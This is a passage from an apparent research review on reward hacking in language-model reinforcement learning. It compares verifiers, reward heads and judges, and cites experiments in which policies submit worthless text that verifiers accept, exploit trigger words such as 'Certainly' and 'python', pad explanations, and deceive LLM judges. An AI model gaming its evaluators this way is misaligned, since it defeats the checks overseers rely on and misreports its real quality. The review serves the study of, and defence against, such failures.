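| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | Yes | 73 | 62 | 18.8 | 55.6 |
| general-verifier 1.5B, fine-tuned | Yes | 90 | 86 | 7.7 | 57.0 |
| xVerify 3B, fine-tuned | No | 90 | 78 | 0.4 | not reported |

The untuned evaluator raised the policy's score by 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. Its fine-tuned version was more accurate but raised the score by only 0.6 points.

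To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o score the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. For about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's. Then the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell sharply, because the policy had learned to submit worthless text that the verifier accepted. The same happened on two other training sets, one of math questions and one of science questions. On the math set, the policy finished at 55.5, compared with 58.7 with the rules alone. After training on the science set, it scored 35.9 on a separate science test, slightly below its score before any training (36.4).

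With xVerify, a direct-verdict verifier, the two rewards differed by at most 0.004 at all seven reported checkpoints, the last at iteration 550. This is good evidence that the policy did not exploit xVerify. The only benchmark score Huang and colleagues give for this run is 21.7 percent on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, compared with 20.4 percent for the best of the other runs. That lead is less than half a problem, so it is weak evidence that xVerify trains a better policy.

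Static accuracy had some predictive value here, since the exploited verifier was the least accurate of the three fine-tuned ones. It did not predict that this verifier would do worse than the untuned model it came from, but the verifier's advantage over that model in static accuracy was small. On the dataset used for training, the combined system accepted 97.3 percent of correct answers with the fine-tuned model and 96.8 percent with the untuned one, at slightly lower precision.

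### Two explanations for the difference

Huang and colleagues offer two reasons why a direct-verdict verifier might be harder to exploit. First, writing out a check before the verdict gives misleading text in the answer another way to affect the verdict, by distorting the check. Second, a verifier that learns only to separate correct from incorrect answers may learn to ignore irrelevant features of the text, while one that learns to write whole explanations has more chances to pick up accidental patterns.

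They did not test either explanation in isolation. xVerify, which another group built, differs from the exploited verifier in its training data and base model, and has twice as many parameters. Size can't be the reason xVerify accepts so few worthless answers, since a version with only 0.5 billion parameters accepted just 0.1 percent of them, but the training data or the base model could be. Isolating the effect of the written check would require training two verifiers from the same base model on the same examples, one with written checks and one without.

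The results for untuned judges also suggest that the written check is not a full explanation. All of these judges reason in writing, but the five general-purpose ones with at least 14 billion parameters accepted only 1.2 to 2.6 percent of the worthless answers on average, though some accepted up to 17 percent of a particular type. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 1.2 percent, while its mathematics-specialised version accepted 12.0 percent. The two have the same format and size, so the tenfold difference must come from what they learned.

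The policy did not exploit every vulnerable verifier. It never exploited general-verifier on any of the three training sets, although that verifier writes out its checks and accepted 7.7 percent of the worthless answers. It also did not exploit the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, which accepted 12.3 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find these verifiers' weaknesses, in which case a stronger policy might succeed.

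### The same design with different labels

Exploitation can also vary between evaluators of identical design. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) compared two process evaluators built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both learned from the solutions in PRM800K and use a small network that outputs a probability of correctness after each step. The supervised evaluator also learned from human labels for the first wrong step, which the unsupervised one never received.

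Its training signal came from the base model's own predictions. The researchers inserted a plus or minus sign after each step and measured how probable the base model found it. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of the two signs after step $t$, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

$$S(j) = \ln p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \ln p_t^+.$$

Suppose the three steps of a solution have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 of getting a plus sign. The probability that the first error is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.25. The first error is therefore most likely at step 2. To make these judgments more reliable, the researchers scored about 13 solutions together, so that the signs on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. They then trained the evaluator to favour high-scoring positions.

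The resulting evaluator located the faulty step in only 33 percent of flawed solutions, even on PRM800K. When choosing the best of eight answers, however, it did about as well as the supervised evaluator, with 60.1 percent correct compared with 60.0.

In reinforcement learning with the supervised evaluator, training collapsed within 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math 7B and after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With the unsupervised evaluator, both policies completed all 532 iterations without signs of reward hacking. The smaller one averaged 47.3 percent on three tests, compared with 43.2 percent when the reward came from checking final answers. A third policy, Qwen2.5 7B, exploited both evaluators, after about 30 iterations with the supervised one and about 100 with the unsupervised one. Its exploit of the unsupervised evaluator was also milder, since its text remained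 mathematically sensible.

The two evaluators differed in both their labels and their training procedure. To separate the effects of each, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third evaluator with the ordinary supervised procedure, but on the unsupervised evaluator's labels instead of human ones. Qwen2.5 7B exploited this evaluator too, again in a milder way. The researchers conclude that the form of reward hacking depends mainly on the pattern of the labels. However, they tested only one policy, and the result doesn't explain why the two mathematical policies never exploited the unsupervised evaluator.

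An evaluator's training data and the formula that converts its verdicts into a reward can also affect how a policy exploits it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained an evaluator to tell human replies from machine-written ones. When its training data contained only isolated replies, the evaluator relied on style, and a policy rewarded according to its verdicts produced replies that sounded human but did not fit the conversation. To correct this, the researchers added examples that included the surrounding dialogue. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy trained with a generative process evaluator outperformed one trained on ground-truth answers in competition mathematics. But policies exploited two other formulas for turning step verdicts into a reward, in opposite ways.

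### Reward heads and critique-based judges

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained policies for Chinese creative writing with a reward head and with a critique-based judge. The judge receives two texts, writes principles suited to the task, criticises both texts and scores each. The table compares the evaluators in static tests, then the policies trained from Qwen3 32B with each evaluator. The quality score comes from a separate evaluator that the developers trained on their own writing tests.

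| Measure | Reward head | Critique-based judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on creative writing (%) | 64.7 | 57.5 |
| Accuracy on everyday writing (%) | 62.8 | 54.8 |
| Accuracy on RewardBench (%) | 92.9 | 87.4 |
| Policy's quality score | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Average length of the policy's answers | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Part of that length spent on needless explanation | 417 | 58 |

The reward head was more accurate in all three static tests but trained the worse policy. About 22 percent of that policy's text was explanation or praise of its own work, compared with 4 percent for the other policy. The reward head did not penalize this stylistic flaw, whereas the other evaluator largely did. Public benchmarks can miss such a flaw. On WritingBench, the policy trained with the reward head scored higher (8.87 compared with 8.29), although some of its answers had become unreadable.

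The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluators' design, because the reward head learned from about 200,000 preference pairs and the judge from about 10,000. Jia and colleagues also used a different reinforcement learning method with each, and the judge always compared an answer with another from the same group. When they started from a policy that had already learned from good examples, the gap in quality shrank from 1.01 to 0.24 points. Human raters preferred the judge's policy on 28 prompts and the reward head's on 18, and saw no difference on 120. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven almost one time in five.

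Policies trained on preferences often produce text that is too long. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists penalties that its method added during training on creative writing. They apply to stories of more than 2,000 words, plots that repeat the same confrontation, and sentimental epilogues. According to one entry, more focused stories in the same group had received lower scores.

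Outside creative writing, *SHE* (2025) reports using both types of evaluator to train a policy that judges whether products match a shopper's search. A reward head raised the policy's F1 by 0.27 points, and a generative evaluator raised it by 0.62. The 0.35-point difference is about the size of the sampling error on 13,000 examples.

None of these studies trained one policy with a reward head and another with a generative judge and then measured factual accuracy or safety, so they don't show which design would let through more wrong dates or overdoses. *EnGRICH* (2026) controls its training runs more tightly, using the same prompts, starting policy and settings for four evaluators, but all four are judges that compare answers in pairs. An informative experiment would apply these controls to a reward head and a generative judge trained on the same preferences, then have people check the policies'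 answers for false statements and dangerous advice.

### Judges with and without written reasoning

Two studies from 2026 compare direct-verdict judges with judges that reason in writing, and reach opposite results. These judges have no correct answer to check against, unlike the verifiers in the mathematics experiments. In both studies, a larger reference judge supplied the labels for training the smaller judges and later scored the policies.

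Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing. Their reference judge had 32 billion parameters, was trained on votes on Reddit stories, and gave direct verdicts. The smaller judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and some reasoned while others gave direct verdicts. The reasoning judges were more accurate in static tests at every size, but the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. When each policy was at its best, those trained with direct judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67 percent of head-to-head contests.

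The result depends heavily on the reference judge. When the researchers asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the direct-verdict policies' stories in 42, close to an even split. A policy could also score high with repetitive writing. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the policy trained against the direct-verdict judge opened with the same line. The two types of judge also had different training objectives, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

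*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used general instructions and a reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, that reasons before giving a verdict. For each smaller judge, the table shows how well it agreed with the reference judge in static tests (100 is perfect agreement) and how the reference judge scored the policies trained against it, late in training.

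| Judge used in training | Agreement | Reference judge's late scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct verdict | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, direct verdict with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning first copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

Static agreement hardly distinguishes the successes from the failures. The two judges with 4 billion parameters differ by less than a point in agreement, but only one trained a policy that the reference judge rated highly. The judge with the highest agreement trained a policy that the reference judge rated poorly.

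Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to get high scores by deceiving language-model judges, including the reference judge, rather than by giving good answers. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to target the deception did not stop it. One such policy, built on Llama 3.1 8B, beat a much stronger model in about 90 percent of creative writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

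In both studies, the design that did better matched the reference judge's. Raychev and colleagues used a reference judge that gives direct verdicts, and direct verdicts did better. Liu and colleagues used one that reasons, and only judges that had copied its reasoning produced high scores. A small judge that resembles the reference judge may miss the same errors, so a policy that exploits the small judge can also score well with the reference judge. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own results but did not test it. If this explanation is correct, neither study shows which design trains policies that people would prefer.

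### Why better detection may not give a better training signal

A static test measures an evaluator on a fixed collection of answers, but during training the policy changes its answers in response to the evaluator's scores. Rare errors can therefore matter far more in training than in testing. Suppose an evaluator accepts 97 percent of correct answers, 2 percent of ordinary wrong answers and 30 percent of one unusual kind of worthless answer. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 test answers, it adds only 0.003 percentage points to the error rate.

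Now suppose the policy solves a certain problem with probability $p$. A genuine attempt earns $0.97p + 0.02(1-p)$ on average, and the worthless answer earns 0.30. The worthless answer pays better whenever

$$p < \frac{0.30 - 0.02}{0.97 - 0.02} \approx 0.29.$$

On any problem that the policy solves less than 29 percent of the time, training favours the worthless answer once the policy has happened to produce it. Improving the evaluator until it accepts 99 percent of correct answers and only 1 percent of ordinary wrong ones would raise its static accuracy, but the threshold would stay at about 30 percent because the improvement would not affect the error that the policy exploits.

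An evaluator can also become less accurate as the policy's answers change. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies, describe a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. In another study they cite, rewording a policy's answers removed 43 percent of the reward it had gained from a process evaluator, so phrasing accounted for much of the apparent progress.

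Training a judge for longer can make it more accurate but less useful for training a policy. Raychev and colleagues saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training. Its accuracy rose from 79.2 percent after 250 steps to 82.3 percent after 300, but training against the earlier version produced the better policy. This may be because the judge was rewarded only for its verdicts, so it could learn reasoning that works on familiar stories but fails on new ones.

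Large differences in accuracy still matter. One of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's review found that judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Smaller gains in accuracy often improve the policy little. Even xVerify, which was far more accurate than a rule-based checker in another study, raised the trained policy's score by only 0.8 points.

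Developers can better estimate how useful an evaluator is for training by checking its verdicts on the policy's own answers throughout training, as Huang and colleagues did using GPT-4o as a second judge. Their check worked partly because GPT-4o had a correct answer to compare with. Where no correct answer exists, the policy may deceive the second judge too, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where people discovered the deception only by reading the outputs.

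## Training a model against an evaluator with a known blind spot

Researchers can build the blind spot themselves instead of relying on a second judge, which the policy may also exploit. They take a task with an exact check, alter a copy of the check so that it makes one kind of mistake, and train a policy on the altered scores while the exact check records the true ones. If nothing else changes, any consistent difference from a policy trained on the exact scores comes from the mistake.

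The exact check matters because the evaluator's verdicts alone cannot reveal its false accepts, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved. The prompts, answers and rewards look the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. Suppose the share of answers that pass, $p$, rises from 60 to 70 percent during training, while the share of wrong answers among them, $q$, rises from 10 to 30 percent. The reward has gone up, but right answers have fallen from 54 to 49 percent of the total. In general, the share of right answers is $p(1-q)$, and it falls whenever

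$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

A developer with only the evaluator's verdicts can measure $p$ but not $q$.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluator's error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and as systematic if that probability also depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as a word the answer contains. A blind spot is therefore a systematic error.

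Let $a$ be the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts at random and $b$ the share of right answers that it rejects at random. If $r^*$ is the true reward (1 or 0) and $\tilde r$ the reward the policy receives, then, as Gupta and Joshi write it,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*.$$

Suppose an evaluator randomly accepts a fraction $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $b$ of right ones. Comparing answers within a group removes the constant $a$, so these random errors only scale the signal by $1-a-b$. For example, if the evaluator accepts half of all wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.5 on average. Rewording a wrong answer doesn't raise that average, so the policy can increase its expected reward only by being right more often.

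Now suppose the evaluator accepts every answer that contains the word "Certainly". A wrong answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Once the policy has produced the word by chance in a wrong answer, training makes the word more likely, and the false-accept rate rises. If the evaluator's errors were random, that rate would stay the same however the policy changed.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

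Egashira and colleagues used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They trained two base models for 500 steps, with one planted error in each run. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct on 500 new problems. Before this training, the models solved about 21 and 16 percent with the sampling settings used in training.

| Planted error | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo3 7B |
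|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
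| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed training, although they reduced OLMo's score by up to 13.5 points within the 500 steps. Systematic false rejects did little damage because the policy learned to avoid the formatting mark. Even when the evaluator rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Systematic false accepts either limited the policy's improvement or ruined training. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the policy began its answers with that word, though its working was mostly sound. Soon nearly every answer passed, so scores within a group no longer differed and learning stopped. When "python" was the trigger, the policy wrote code it could not run and made up the output, and its arithmetic collapsed.

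To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured each phrase's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of answers containing the phrase, scored with the exact check relative to other answers to the same question. They then trained OLMo with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers. Before training, "to the result" appeared in 12.1 percent of answers and "reason step by" in 12.8 percent, so neither could cause more than about 13 false accepts per 100 answers at the start. The conditional advantage was 0.27 for "to the result" and −0.13 for "reason step by". The policy trained with "to the result" ended with a true reward of 0.68, while the one trained with "reason step by" learned to repeat the prompt without answering and ended at 0.02. Random error at 20 percent caused more false accepts at the start, about 17 per 100 answers, yet OLMo still reached 89.7 percent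 in that longer run.

Reducing the number of false accepts can make the trained policy less accurate. When the evaluator accepted near misses on only one side of the true value, it initially made fewer false accepts than when it accepted them on both sides, but the policy ended up less accurate. One-sided errors probably push the policy toward consistent over- or underestimates.

The damage also depends on the policy and on how often the evaluator accepts "python". An instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote the word during training, so the evaluator's blind spot did it no harm. The two base models did not exploit the blind spot when the evaluator accepted "python" only half the time.

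Using the exact check at every tenth step was enough to remove most of the limit on learning, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the trigger, but alongside correct working.

### An exact score for the reasons behind a decision

In arithmetic, the only measure of quality is whether the final answer is correct. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which the explanation also has an exact score. A list of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action, such as sending an email, based on up to ten features of the situation, including the user's role and the email's destination. The model being trained receives the rules, the situation and the decision, and must explain the decision in two to four sentences.

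There are 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to check them all. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the same decision whatever the other features are. It is a minimal reason if removing any one feature would break that guarantee. Let $E$ be the set of features an explanation cites, $U$ all the features that belong to at least one minimal reason, and $m$ any single minimal reason. The true score is F1, as for the safety filters, with precision and recall defined as

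$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \max_m \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}.$$

The program also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded this score in seven ways. One version checks only that the explanation states the right decision. Another, the sufficiency score, measures how far the cited features guarantee the decision. It doesn't penalize padding, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added. A recall-only version, which drops $P$, has the same weakness. Of the other four, one makes random errors in reading which features are cited, one treats related features as interchangeable, one uses a rule list with one rule missing, and one uses a language model to identify the cited features.

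### Selection error

Before training, the researchers tested each evaluator on texts whose cited features they controlled. Selection error is the probability that an evaluator prefers the worse of two texts with different true scores, with ties counting as half. It is similar to $D$, the measure for planted errors, but covers all such pairs and counts failures instead of successes. An evaluator is optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low.

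Suppose the rules block an email because it contains credentials, goes to a public address and comes from a user who has not logged in. Here are three invented explanations, all of which state the right decision:

| Explanation | Features cited | True score | Sufficiency score | Decision-only score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | The three that matter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Padded | Those three and five others | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
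| Partial | One of the three | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The sufficiency score ties precise with padded and ranks the other two pairs correctly, so its selection error is $(0.5+0+0)/3 = 0.17$. The decision-only score ties all three pairs, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as guessing. Both scores are optimistic, by an average of 0.12 for the sufficiency score and 0.32 for the decision-only score.

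In the test, the sufficiency score had a selection error of 0.208, and the decision-only score had a selection error of 0.504. An evaluator missing an important rule got 10 percent of all decisions wrong, but its selection error was only 0.042. It seldom misjudged which explanation was better, and the policy learns from that comparison.

### What training did

The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps against each evaluator. The model's explanations had a true score of 0.731 before training. The table gives the true score after training on 96 situations under new rule lists, with two figures where the researchers ran training twice. The selection errors come from a second audit, which used rule lists like those in training.

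| Evaluator used in training | Selection error | Average error in score | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| One rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
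| Related features interchangeable | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model identifies the features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the evaluator scored the final explanations at 0.940, although their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, raising the average number cited from 6.0 to 7.5. One late explanation cited eight features, but only three mattered, exactly as in the padded example. The explanations also shrank from 65 to 57 words, so a developer monitoring length would have missed the padding.

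The decision-only evaluator gave no signal in 137 of 150 steps, because all eight explanations in the step's group stated the right decision and earned the same score. The final score of 0.714 is within sampling error of the starting point. This evaluator neither penalized nor rewarded bad reasons, so the main harm was that the policy didn't improve as it did with the exact score.

Training with the language-model judge did no measurable harm. The final score was 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 when training with the exact score. But the judge, a Claude Haiku model, only listed the features an explanation cited, and a formula did the rest of the scoring. The result comes from one run and doesn't show that a judge is safe when it assesses a whole answer.

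Random misreading did about as much damage here as the blind spot for padding, which seems to contradict the arithmetic results. One reason is that each explanation involves ten features, so a 15 percent error rate on each feature affects 80 percent of explanations. Misreading also tends to add false citations to a short list and remove citations from a long one. The average error therefore depends on what the explanation contains, so the errors are not random in Egashira and colleagues' strict sense.

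Arunkumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that optimistic errors are more harmful. They fitted

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u,$$

where damage is the shortfall from the exact-score runs, $s$ is selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which the explanations' scores differed. The fitted $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic evaluators and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For padding and 15 percent misreading, the difference depends on $u$. Their selection errors and damage were nearly equal, but the padding runs had a usable signal in only about 60 percent of steps. Optimistic errors have a clearer practical disadvantage, which is that they hide the damage. The misreading evaluator underestimated the policy, while the sufficiency evaluator reported near-perfect scores.

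### Replication and limits

The researchers repeated the experiment with different software and two small models, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3.5-mini. In all ten new comparisons, training on the sufficiency score gave a worse result than training on the exact score, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. But the differences were only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. The fitted formula had predicted a difference of 0.311 for the first of these runs, but the actual difference was 0.084. The number of trainable weights and the numerical precision did not explain the discrepancy.

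The replication supports the distinction between optimistic and pessimistic errors more directly than the original runs do. With closely matched settings, Qwen3 4B lost 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs with padding, and 0.018 and 0.012 in two runs with 15 percent misreading. The loss with the recall-only evaluator was 0.122. The loss also depended on the policy's ability. Phi lost only 0.017 at first, but 0.087 after longer preparatory training.

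The padding also carried over to five public rule sets that the policy had never encountered. The policy cited nearly everything relevant, with a recall of 0.965, but its precision of 0.702 was about the lowest of the models tested. Its combined score was still the highest because the formula happened to favour long lists on these rules, which shows that a single quality score can hide a flaw that training has spread.

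These results all come from one narrow task and models with about 4 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues found the same patterns in a 32-billion-parameter model, but only on arithmetic. In both studies the researchers knew what to look for, and a simple rule defined most of the flaws.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

Existing evaluators have many weaknesses, and a policy may never exploit some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which weakness a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy produces a type of worthless answer by how often the evaluator accepts that type. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, a type that it produces 2 percent of the time and the evaluator accepts 60 percent of the time receives about 3.1 rewards per step. A type produced 0.5 percent of the time and accepted 90 percent of the time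 receives only about 1.2, although the evaluator is more likely to accept it.

This product identified the first exploited type in all 12 main runs with exploitation, while the acceptance rate alone identified it in six. It also helps explain why Huang and colleagues' policy exploited a fine-tuned verifier but not the less accurate model it was fine-tuned from. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both verifiers and found that the fine-tuned one accepted two common types of worthless answer far more often than the original did. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where honest attempts seldom earned a reward. The weaknesses were natural, but Lyu and colleagues had to teach their 1.5-billion-parameter policy to produce the worthless answers, which it almost never wrote on its own.

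On open-ended tasks, exploitation of the evaluator also depends on what the policy already does. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for one stylistic feature, such as self-praise, to a language-model judge's score. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478, and generally sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers. A fault in judging style can also make the content of answers worse. On health questions, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the benchmark score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without it raised the score to 47.4.

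Some naturally occurring false accepts do almost no harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the policy scored only 0.20 points below one trained with more thorough tests. The share of false accepts did not grow over 400 steps. Each gap in the tests belonged to one task, so exploiting it did not help the policy on other tasks.

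*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this difference by training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One evaluator accepted an arbitrary 35 percent of wrong answers, always the same ones. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 percent of the models' wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36 percent on new questions, which is the chance rate. The models had memorized which wrong answers the evaluator accepted, and those answers had no pattern that could be applied to new questions.

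### Blind spots from architecture and pretraining

Mistakes about a whole kind of question did spread to new questions. One of Yue and Vance's judges, a Qwen model with a strict threshold, rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Republic. After training against this judge, Llama 3.1 8B refused to name 98 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. To confirm the cause, the researchers copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Refusals rose from 5 percent when all 12 passed to 90 percent when all 12 failed.

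The judge's doubt about these capitals was not planted deliberately, and judges from four developers shared it. Policies trained against a majority vote of five judges still refused to answer about most of these capitals. Similar pretraining text could explain the overlap, but the study did not vary pretraining. The study also concerns false rejects, which led the policy to withhold correct answers. A blind spot that makes a judge accept wrong answers might spread differently.

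Neither main study varied the evaluator's architecture or base model. Their results apply best to blind spots that make full reward easier to earn with a flawed answer. Blindness to padding is one case, because listing every feature is easier than finding the three that matter. Blindness to omissions is probably another, because any policy can leave out a difficult point. The results apply less well to a reward head that scores 1 gram and 2 grams alike. It doesn't penalise the overdose, but writing "2" is no easier than writing "1", so training should not favour the higher dose unless it accompanies something else that the evaluator rewards.

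A direct test would start with evaluators that differ only in architecture or only in base model, such as reward heads built on Weller and colleagues' matched encoders and decoders. Before training, researchers would measure how often each evaluator accepts particular flaws and how often the policy produces them. They would then train a copy of the policy against each evaluator and count the flaws with an independent check.
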